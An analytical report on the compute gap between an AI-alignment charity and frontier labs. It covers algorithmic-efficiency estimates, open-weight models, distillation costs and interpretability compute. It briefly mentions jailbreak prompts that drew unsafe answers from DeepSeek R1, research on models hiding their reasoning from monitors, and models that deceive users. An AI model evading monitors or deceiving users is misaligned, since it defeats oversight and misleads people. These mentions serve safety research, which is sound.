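The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to choose a level of performance and track how much compute a model needs to reach it. Between 2012 and 2019, the training compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model, fell 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. But *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that the measured rate can vary about tenfold depending on the level chosen. Better methods look unimportant when the level is easy, because early models could reach it with a little more compute, but they seem to explain almost all the progress when the level is hard.

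The best-known estimate for language models comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, based on hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The calculation also wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times lower.

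Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different approach. Most tests of AI systems become too easy within a year or two, so no single test can measure progress for long. They therefore combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

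where k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that share the same methods and data. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The three families give separate estimates of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range is from 1 to 50. A value of 1 would mean that methods had not improved at all.

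The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimated much higher rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on a widely used index, it finds the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less compute than any before them, then fits a trend line. The median rate across these scores is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. As a check, the full post compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one came out seven and a half months later and did better with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model was trained to reason at length and the older one was not.

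Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of Ho's co-authors, doubted that the method was reliable because the rates for individual scores ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. He also pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and that reasoning models partly make up for less training by using more compute for each answer. But he agreed that threefold a year is too low for catching up. For one particular score, Shah predicted that the compute needed would fall about 13-fold in a year, and MIRI's author predicted 20-fold.

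| Estimate | Gain per year | Uncertainty | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Initial training on general text, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Frontier models, excluding those trained on a stronger model's outputs |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 | How fast others catch up, by any method, 2023–2025 |

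The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The 2024 paper leaves out post-training, and so misses the gains from teaching models to reason. MIRI measures catch-up, which is often faster than progress at the frontier because the followers know that the goal is reachable and can learn from the leader's models. The choice of method also matters. When Ho and colleagues fitted trend lines much as MIRI did, they got a median of about tenfold. The Epoch AI essay, written by someone who worked on some of these estimates, gives a guess of about tenfold a year for the overall rate, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50.

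Catch-up is the more relevant measure for a charity, since it would nearly always be following someone else. But the efficient models in MIRI's data include some from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which can afford far more experiments, so a charity should probably plan for a slower rate.

### How long catching up takes

The lag is the time that passes before a smaller developer can match what the frontier could do earlier. If the smaller developer's compute stays the same and its methods improve at a steady rate, then

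lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

| Compute gap | Gain of 3 a year | Gain of 6 a year | Gain of 16 a year | Gain of 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

In the middle case for 2028, the charity's final run uses about 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundredth of the rough estimate for Anthropic's largest run of 2026. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed sixfold each year, a run of that size could match the 2026 model in the middle of 2029. At threefold a year, it would take until early 2031. If cheaper chips let the charity's money buy 49% more compute each year, the lag behind the 2026 model at the sixfold rate would fall from 2.6 years to 2.1.

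By the time better algorithms let the charity train a given model, the company would have a much better one. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of rising efficiency: an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets each developer get more from the compute it has. Suppose methods become six times as efficient. A model that used to take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP now takes 10²⁵, so the charity can train it. But the company's 10²⁷ FLOP are now equivalent to 6 × 10²⁷ with the old methods, so it can build a model that nobody could build before. If a dangerous behaviour first appears in models of that size, the charity has to wait before it can reproduce the behaviour in a model of its own.

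At any given time, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute and equally good methods would score about 0.39 points lower on the capability scale, a little over a third of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. With a thousandth of the compute, it would score 1.16 points lower, slightly more than that whole difference.

Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rises by about 0.55 points a year, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about eight months behind, and one with a thousandth is about two years behind. These lags are shorter than those in the table because they assume that the smaller developer's compute grows as fast as the larger one's. If its compute stays the same, better methods raise its score by only 0.3 points a year, and it falls further behind.

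### When better methods narrow the gap

Shared progress doesn't change the ratio of effective compute, which depends on how fast each side's total grows:

next year's gap = this year's gap × company's growth ÷ charity's growth

The charity therefore has to gain more from better methods than the company does, and the company's growing budget makes this harder. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If Anthropic's methods also improved sixfold a year, a charity with a constant budget, paying the same prices, would have to improve its own 24-fold a year to stop the gap from growing. If Anthropic's spending levelled off, any improvement beyond sixfold would narrow the gap.

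A poorer developer might improve its algorithms faster, because it can't solve a problem by adding chips and loses less money if a risky idea fails. The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company with much less compute than its American rivals. Its R1 reasoning model took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI's o1, released a few months earlier, took ten times as much.

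Multi-head latent attention, one of DeepSeek's best-known methods, reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that the original Transformer needed so much memory for long texts that chips would have spent nearly all their time waiting. A 2019 method solved this but made models worse. Later methods, including DeepSeek's, recovered most of the lost quality while using little memory.

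People without a large company behind them also make useful discoveries. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants developed Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training. It cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. That is a speedup of about 1.26 times, and ten such speedups would make training about ten times faster if they multiplied perfectly.

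A charity might also find methods that companies have overlooked. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favour large models because companies were building ever larger ones. A charity that looked for methods suited to runs of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP might find some that help it much more than they help a company training at 10²⁷ FLOP. Such methods would narrow the gap even if the charity published them. Nobody has shown that many exist, but looking for them would be a sensible use of a small research budget.

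### Why companies usually gain more

New methods need testing, and companies can afford more tests. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other methods can fail on small models but work on larger ones. Training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, OpenAI's small model from 2019, yet it became one of the most important advances a few years later. A charity that can only run tests on small models might drop such an idea.

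Some methods also save proportionally more compute in larger runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models of up to 29 million parameters. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it largely replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold, and to those of 2023 about 352-fold. Most of the other improvements they tested gave small gains that stayed the same at every size.

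Together, these findings suggest that progress up to 2023 made training about 3,360 times as efficient for the largest runs, but less than 100 times as efficient for very small ones. The Transformer also made an existing compute gap matter more. By the paper's numbers, its advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, so once two developers had both switched to it, a tenfold gap between them made as much difference as a 22-fold gap would have made with LSTMs.

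These numbers are uncertain because, as Epoch AI notes, the experiments were tiny and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. They also leave out most of the gains from better data, which may account for the larger part of recent progress. A small developer can benefit from good public datasets, which anyone can download, but the most valuable data is increasingly made to order, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it.

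Pay is another advantage for the companies. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. According to Epoch AI, pay at the first two is still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. A charity could match the salary but has no shares to offer.

Companies can also copy a charity's ideas, probably faster than the charity can copy theirs. In 2021 a small academic team produced RoseTTAFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of hearing how well Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 worked. The team had little information about the method but came fairly close. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. By contrast, Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the central idea of o1 about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

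Secrecy could help a charity keep an advantage, but it would be awkward because non-profit researchers often want to publish, and staff who leave take what they know with them. Still, an alignment effort has a good reason to keep a powerful training method secret, since publishing it would speed up the companies it worries about.

Companies have secret methods too, and more of them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how shared progress helps developers with small budgets catch up, and notes that secret methods could slow this substantially. These developers would still keep catching up in the long run if some progress was shared. But for an alignment effort with only a few years to do its work, a substantial delay could be as bad as never catching up.

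### Chinese developers as a test

Chinese AI companies are the best real test of whether good methods can make up for less compute. They employ excellent researchers, study American models closely and publish important methods of their own. MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent at most about $700 million on compute in 2025, which is less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent but still several times the charity's compute budget in the middle case.

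According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have stayed a fairly constant distance behind the best American ones on its capability index. Epoch attributes this to an overall compute gap that has probably not changed much either, although the data on total budgets is poor. One would expect this pattern if both sides benefit about equally from new methods. If using compute more efficiently gave the side with less of it a large advantage, its models should have been catching up.

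Epoch AI concludes that neither inventing methods nor copying them is likely to make up for a tenfold compute gap. Training on a stronger model's outputs helps more, but probably not enough. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, and the rival would meanwhile keep improving. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

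The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies face export controls on chips, and some may care more about selling a cheap model than about having the best one. But a charity has less money than they do and would struggle to hire as many good engineers, so it would probably do worse in the same competition.

### What one insight would have to be worth

To close a gap of 10, 100 or 1,000 by itself, a new method would have to make the charity's training 10, 100 or 1,000 times as efficient without helping the company. The largest known gains are as follows:

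| Innovation | Estimated efficiency gain | Main developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer in place of the LSTM | 77-fold at the scale of 2017, 352-fold at the scale of 2023 | Google |
| Training models to reason | About 10-fold on some tests | OpenAI |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023 | DeepMind |
| Muon | 1.26-fold in one small contest | Contest participants |

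A secret insight as good as reasoning training would be just enough to close a tenfold gap. Closing a hundredfold gap would take something like another Transformer, and no single known innovation would close a thousandfold gap. Estimates of the Transformer's gain at the scale of its early years are below 100-fold. Besides the 77-fold figure, Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates of 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold.

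Several smaller discoveries help less in combination than their separate gains suggest, because the gains overlap. Multiplying the separate gains of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gives 21.7-fold, but all of them together achieved only 7.9-fold. Epoch AI's list of estimates also includes post-training techniques worth 5-fold to 30-fold each. Because of overlap, two techniques worth tenfold each may not close a hundredfold gap.

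The insight would also have to come from the smaller developer. Google developed the Transformer and OpenAI developed reasoning training, and both companies had a great deal of compute. Discovering these ideas might not have required so much, but the companies could test them at a useful scale and quickly build on the results. Both ideas then spread to competitors. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute.

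Even a secret insight would not keep a charity level with the company for long. If the gap widens 3.4-fold a year, the current trend for the largest runs, a tenfold gain in efficiency offsets less than two years of growth. At 1.7-fold a year, which is more realistic, it offsets a little over four. Such a gain could still be valuable if the charity needed to run one urgent experiment, for example on a behaviour that appears only in models slightly beyond its reach. It would be a poor basis for a ten-year plan to compete with the frontier, because the charity would need another discovery as large every few years, and the company would be making discoveries too.

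### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems are starting to do some of the work of improving AI, which could change how much a developer gains from its compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, engineers working on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This suggests AI is helping them, although writing code is only part of research.

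Fully automated research still seems some way off. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that the slowest step limits the whole process. If AI makes half of a project's work a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up the other half, the project still takes about half as long as before. In October 2026, Epoch AI's answer to whether AI could automate AI research was "Not yet".

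Outsiders have trouble checking how much faster the companies' research has become. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small survey and overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. METR published its own assessment of Anthropic in November. According to a summary by Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers move faster. If Anthropic is right, it already has methods or knowledge that would help a smaller developer and that it does not intend to share.

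Automated research would probably favour the developers with the most compute. At present a charity is further behind a large company in chips than in people. Suppose the company has 120 times the charity's compute but only 20 times as many researchers (1,000 compared with 50). If AI systems did all the research, each side's workforce would depend on how many chips it could spare to run them, and the company's advantage in researchers could also rise to 120-fold. Its AI researchers might be better too, since it could use its newest model before selling it to anyone else.

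Adding AI researchers would not speed up progress in proportion, because somebody has to divide the work between them and combine the results. They would also need chips for their experiments. If the methods they found worked best in large runs, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* implies that a developer would need enough training compute for such runs to benefit fully. These limits would slow the largest companies too, but the compute needed for experiments and large runs would hold a charity back more.

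A charity could still gain a lot, in absolute terms, from AI systems that do research. It has trouble hiring good people, and Epoch AI reports that the price of AI is falling about 13-fold a year, so a small team might soon rent help it could never have hired. Such help would be most useful for research that needs many hours of careful work but little training compute, such as searching for errors in experiments or analysing the inner workings of an existing model.

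## What can be gained by building on other developers' models

An alignment effort can build on models for which other developers have already paid for the most expensive work. It can download an open-weight model and train it further, or it can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Building on other developers' models could save a charity years. In the middle case, a charity that relied on better algorithms alone would need until about 2029 to match the largest training run of 2026. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download on the day they come out, have recently been only three to seven months behind the best closed ones.

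### Further training of an open-weight model

A charity that starts from an open-weight model skips the main training run and pays only for what comes after it, mostly post-training. For example, *Olmo 3* puts the cost of chip time for DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, at $5.576 million. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the cost of the post-training that produced R1 at $294,000, about 5% of the combined sum. Both figures assume $2 an hour for H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, and exclude salaries and most of the earlier experiments.

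DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding or logic, and a program scored them by checking the final result or running the code. Training then made the model more likely to give answers that scored above the average for that question, and less likely to give those that scored below it. After 10,400 rounds of 32 questions, the model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training took a little over eight days on 512 chips. An alignment effort could use the same procedure with a different scoring rule, for instance one that rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know.

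Suppose a charity has $10 million for compute, as in the low case. At the November 2026 price of $2.95 an hour, that buys about 3.4 million H100-hours, enough to repeat all of R1's post-training 23 times. A sensible project would leave room for trials and tests, so the budget might look like this:

| Use | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on smaller models | 600,000 | $1.8 million |
| Ten full-size runs like R1's post-training | 1,470,000 | $4.3 million |
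| Testing the resulting models | 700,000 | $2.1 million |
| Failed runs and idle time | 600,000 | $1.8 million |

With ten runs, researchers could train five models with a new safety method and five without it, to tell a real effect from chance. If the charity first had to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 itself, that would cost about $8.2 million at the same price, even with no mistakes. The charity could then afford about four of the ten runs and no trials or tests.

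The charity also benefits from the original developer's research and engineering, which may be worth more than the computing time. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is slightly less than Apertus took, and would cost about $12 million in rented compute. But Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's capability index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5. A charity with $12 million could not expect to train a comparable model itself, because it would first need the experiments and engineers behind the result.

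The newest open-weight models are harder to handle. The parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes even in a compressed 4-bit form, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Holding them in memory takes twenty H100s. Ordinary training also stores several extra numbers for every parameter and can need about thirty times as much memory. That is more than the combined memory of the 390 H100s that $10 million would rent for a year. The charity could rent more chips for a shorter time, choose a smaller model, or freeze the original parameters and train a small set of added ones.

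Just running Kimi K3 takes at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If these rent for as much as B300s did in November 2026, keeping one copy running would cost roughly $500,000 to $760,000 a year. Smaller models are cheaper but weaker. In a comparison by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

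### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation starts with a large collection of questions. The stronger model, the teacher, answers them, and the developer throws out answers that are wrong or badly written. The developer then trains the weaker model, the student, to reproduce the remaining answers token by token, including the teacher's reasoning if the developer can get it. In the original, stricter sense of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. These contain more information than the finished text, but companies that sell access to closed models rarely provide them in full.

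DeepSeek used R1 as a teacher for six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series and Meta's Llama series. It collected 800,000 examples, which at about 5,000 tokens each come to 4 billion tokens, and trained each student on them two or three times over. (Epoch AI describes this as the stricter kind of distillation, but DeepSeek's paper describes training on the examples themselves.)

Training a student model on another model's answers is cheap. For a student with 32 billion parameters, three passes through 4 billion tokens take about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which costs less than $5,000 in rented compute. DeepSeek spent another 5,000 chip-hours, worth about $15,000 at November's price, on creating training examples. Buying the answers from a closed model could cost more. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $40,000.

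Some developers seem to have collected far more. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with it. If each was about 10,000 tokens long, MiniMax got 100 billion tokens, which would cost $1 million at the same illustrative price.

Epoch AI gives these scores for R1 and four of its students:

| Model | Parameters active at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
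|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has about 660 billion parameters, of which each token uses only 37 billion, and even the largest student in the table is about a twentieth of R1's total size. The students keep most of R1's ability on MATH, a set of competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME's, but lose much more on the harder tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four possible answers each, the smallest student's 33.8% is not far above the 25% that guessing would achieve.

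For small models, distillation also works better than reinforcement learning alone. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a comparison by DeepSeek in which a distilled model averaged 71.55 across several tests, against 58.45 for a similar model trained only by reinforcement learning. The French company Mistral found a much smaller advantage with a 24-billion-parameter model, 60.71 against 58.91, so a charity should not count on gains as large as DeepSeek's.

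### How much compute distillation saves

Distillation saves much more compute on some tests than on others. Epoch AI estimates that the distilled Qwen models reached their GPQA scores with several times less main-training compute than ordinary models would need, and their MATH scores with at least hundreds of times less. A developer who cares only about school mathematics can save a great deal of compute, but an alignment effort usually wants a model that resembles frontier models in many ways at once.

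Olmo 3 is a better guide to broad ability. Ai2 trained it partly on other models' outputs, and it came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B with about six times fewer training tokens. Since the two models have the same number of parameters, the main training run also took roughly a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI describes Olmo 3 as having outperformed its rivals on several tests, which is true, but the full results are mixed:

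| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 57.5 | 67.3 |

Ai2 combined distillation with careful selection of its training text, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as the most that distillation could have contributed.

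OpenAI's GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. However, OpenAI's mini models do much worse than the full-size models on some tests, especially those that require knowing many facts.

From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold, if the student is to keep a broad range of abilities. The saving is limited because small students lose ability and may do well mainly on the tests their developers aimed for. To reason well in many different settings, students also need their own reinforcement learning, which takes more compute and engineering. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's full range of abilities.

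If distillation reduces the compute needed fivefold, then in the middle case it would narrow the gap between the charity's final run and Anthropic's largest in 2026 from about a hundredfold to about twentyfold. That is worth the few tens of thousands of dollars it would cost. But a charity gains more by starting with a strong open-weight model, whose developer may already have used distillation.

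### How far behind open-weight models are

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models on each day from January to late May 2026. They took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. Epoch's earlier study found an average of three months for 2023 to October 2025.

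Several later estimates cover particular abilities or newer models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) of skill at breaking into computer systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of similar tests. Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. The latest figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compares new models with earlier frontier scores.

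| Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI's simulated attack on a company network | Mid-2026 | About 7 months |
| Mozilla's trend for task length | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry's cyber index | 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | 2026 | About 7 months |
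| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon's Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Most of the 2026 leaders are Chinese. In mid-2026 they included GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Kimi K3 then became the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard of Arena, a widely followed ranking site, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and multi-step tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the best models available at about the start of September.

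The true lag is probably longer than these figures suggest. Developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests, and *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, so a measured lag of four months could really be seven or eight. Private tests may exaggerate the gap, though, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which don't always run them well. Models that companies keep to themselves would also make the true lag longer, since public comparisons can't include them.

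It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag in cyber skills fell from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. But according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, closed models' lead on Mozilla's average of several tests fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025. It then grew to 3.3 points as closed reasoning models improved. Closed models still lead in reasoning, finding information in long texts and complicated multi-step tasks. These abilities matter for alignment research, much of which concerns AI systems that work for hours without supervision.

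A charity's own work adds to the delay. If it takes three months to adapt and test a model that was four months behind the frontier when it was released, its results describe abilities that frontier models had seven months earlier.

### Permission and access

The standard terms of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have long forbidden customers from using the companies' model outputs to develop competing models. A non-profit group that sells nothing might argue that it is not a competitor, but it could lose its account before anyone settled the question. It would do better to ask for written permission, which a company might give for safety research. A company could still refuse to let the group publish the resulting model, because rivals could then use it too.

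Another solution is to use an open-weight teacher with a permissive licence. Epoch AI's database classes DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted, but the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted. A charity therefore has to check the licence of each model it uses, including the student it starts from.

Permission to distil a model doesn't help if the company withholds it. Frontier labs can keep their strongest systems for themselves or offer them only to selected customers, for safety or commercial reasons. An outsider can then distil only the weaker models sold to the public.

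Developers can also change their minds about publishing their models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in July 2024 arguing for open models, but Meta later moved towards closed releases and then said that it would "eventually" offer open versions of its next models. Alibaba still publishes many models but keeps its best ones closed. Baidu, another Chinese company, moved the other way and published ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success. If the leading developers all stopped publishing, a charity could keep using the copies it had downloaded, but those would fall further and further behind the frontier.

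### Inherited flaws

A charity that builds on another developer's model usually doesn't know what data the model was trained on. Mozilla counted 16 notable open-weight releases, and none came with the full account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition of open-source AI. If such a model deceives its users, researchers can study how it does so but can't easily trace the behaviour to particular training texts.

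When a model's training data is hidden, an alignment effort could also easily mistake a useless method for a successful one. If the model has already seen the test questions, further training may raise its score simply by bringing out memorised answers. *Olmo 3* cites experiments in which rewards unrelated to correct answers worked about as well as proper ones, and names contaminated data as a possible cause. Olmo and Apertus avoid much of this problem because their developers publish the training data, but both are far weaker than the best open-weight models.

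A downloaded model may also lack safeguards. When DeepSeek tested R1 with prompts designed to get round its safety training, 85.9% of its answers were unsafe. The figure was 4.3% with the separate filter DeepSeek runs on its own service, but people who download R1 do not get that filter. This is useful for researchers who want to study an unprotected model, but a charity that offers an adapted model to the public has to build its own protection. It should also retest the model after every round of training, because further training can weaken its existing safeguards.

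Distillation can also pass on the teacher model's faults. A developer can remove answers that fail an automated check, but no simple check can catch every misleading explanation or subtle bias.

### Why followers stay behind

A student model trained only on a teacher model's answers has no examples of how to solve problems the teacher can't. It may become cheaper to run than the teacher and more reliable on a few tasks, but copying alone is very unlikely to make it more capable overall. Starting from an open-weight model has a similar limitation, because the model was already behind the frontier when it was released.

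Reinforcement learning can improve a model beyond its starting point. The large gain on AIME described earlier came without a teacher model, because a program could check the answers. With a good scoring rule, a charity might beat every closed model at one narrow task, such as finding a certain kind of error in code. To surpass the best models in general, however, it would need many tasks, experiments and chips, and would again be competing for compute, which it had tried to avoid.

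Mozilla's figures might seem to contradict this, but the trend they show may not last. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would close the 4.4-month lag in about eleven months and take the lead in the second half of 2027. But developers can improve their models faster than a leader while they are copying it, and they have less left to copy as they catch up. Mozilla also advocates open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. The extrapolation would be more convincing if the developers of open-weight models had as much compute as the leading closed labs.

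### When following is enough

Being a few months behind does little harm if older models already show the behaviour under study. For example, researchers who want to know whether a model can hide its reasoning from a monitor can use any model strong enough to do it. An open-weight model can even be better than a newer closed one, because researchers can inspect and change its internal calculations and repeat the experiment years later on exactly the same model.

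Building on other developers' models is also enough to develop a method that AI companies will later apply to their own systems. A charity can test the method on open-weight models of different sizes and see whether its effect grows or shrinks with model size. A company is more likely to try the method on a frontier model if it has worked on Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models than if it has worked on only one model.

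A charity cannot answer every question by building on open-weight models. To learn what happens when developers leave dangerous material out of the training data, it has to control the main training run, at least for a small model. To warn the public about a new danger before a company releases a model, it has to test that model, which takes the company's permission more than it takes chips, because an open-weight equivalent may not exist until months later.

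## How much compute alignment research needs

A large compute gap matters to an alignment effort only if its work needs compute on the scale of a frontier lab's. Researchers who study existing models can often manage with a few chips. Those who develop alignment methods need more, particularly to show that a method works on large models. Only an organisation that wants to build the leading AI system has to match the companies' budgets.

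### Theory and the study of existing models

Theoretical work needs the least compute. A proof needs none, and theorists who test their ideas usually start with tiny models. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained and tested toy models in about 30 minutes each on an Nvidia 3090, a chip made for video games. Its experiments on language models took about 24 hours per autoencoder on an A100, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Each autoencoder would cost roughly $20 at late-2026 prices.

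Sparse autoencoders are a common tool in interpretability research. Each is a small network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It represents that activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature stands for something people can recognise, such as a language or a type of error. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training 90 autoencoders on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. This took 114 hours on two A800 chips, or about $200 worth of compute.

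Covering a whole model takes far more compute. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the two smaller ones. Training them took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so the set took at least 6 × 10²² FLOP and would cost about $130,000 to repeat. Google DeepMind (2024) put the figure at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, which is nearly the same amount.

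Storage could cost a charity more than the chips. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of the models' internal activity. Renting that much space would cost about $450,000 a month, at an illustrative price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month. They found that storing the data for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than generating it again, but Google owns its disks, and a charity paying cloud prices might do better to generate the data as needed.

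The next version, Gemma Scope 2, was larger. It covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes for it. If compute grew in line with storage, the project took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or $600,000 worth, though this is only a guess. Some of the new tools follow features across several layers at once. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, explain that doubling the number of layers would normally quadruple the computation for such a tool, but that specialised code kept the increase to about double.

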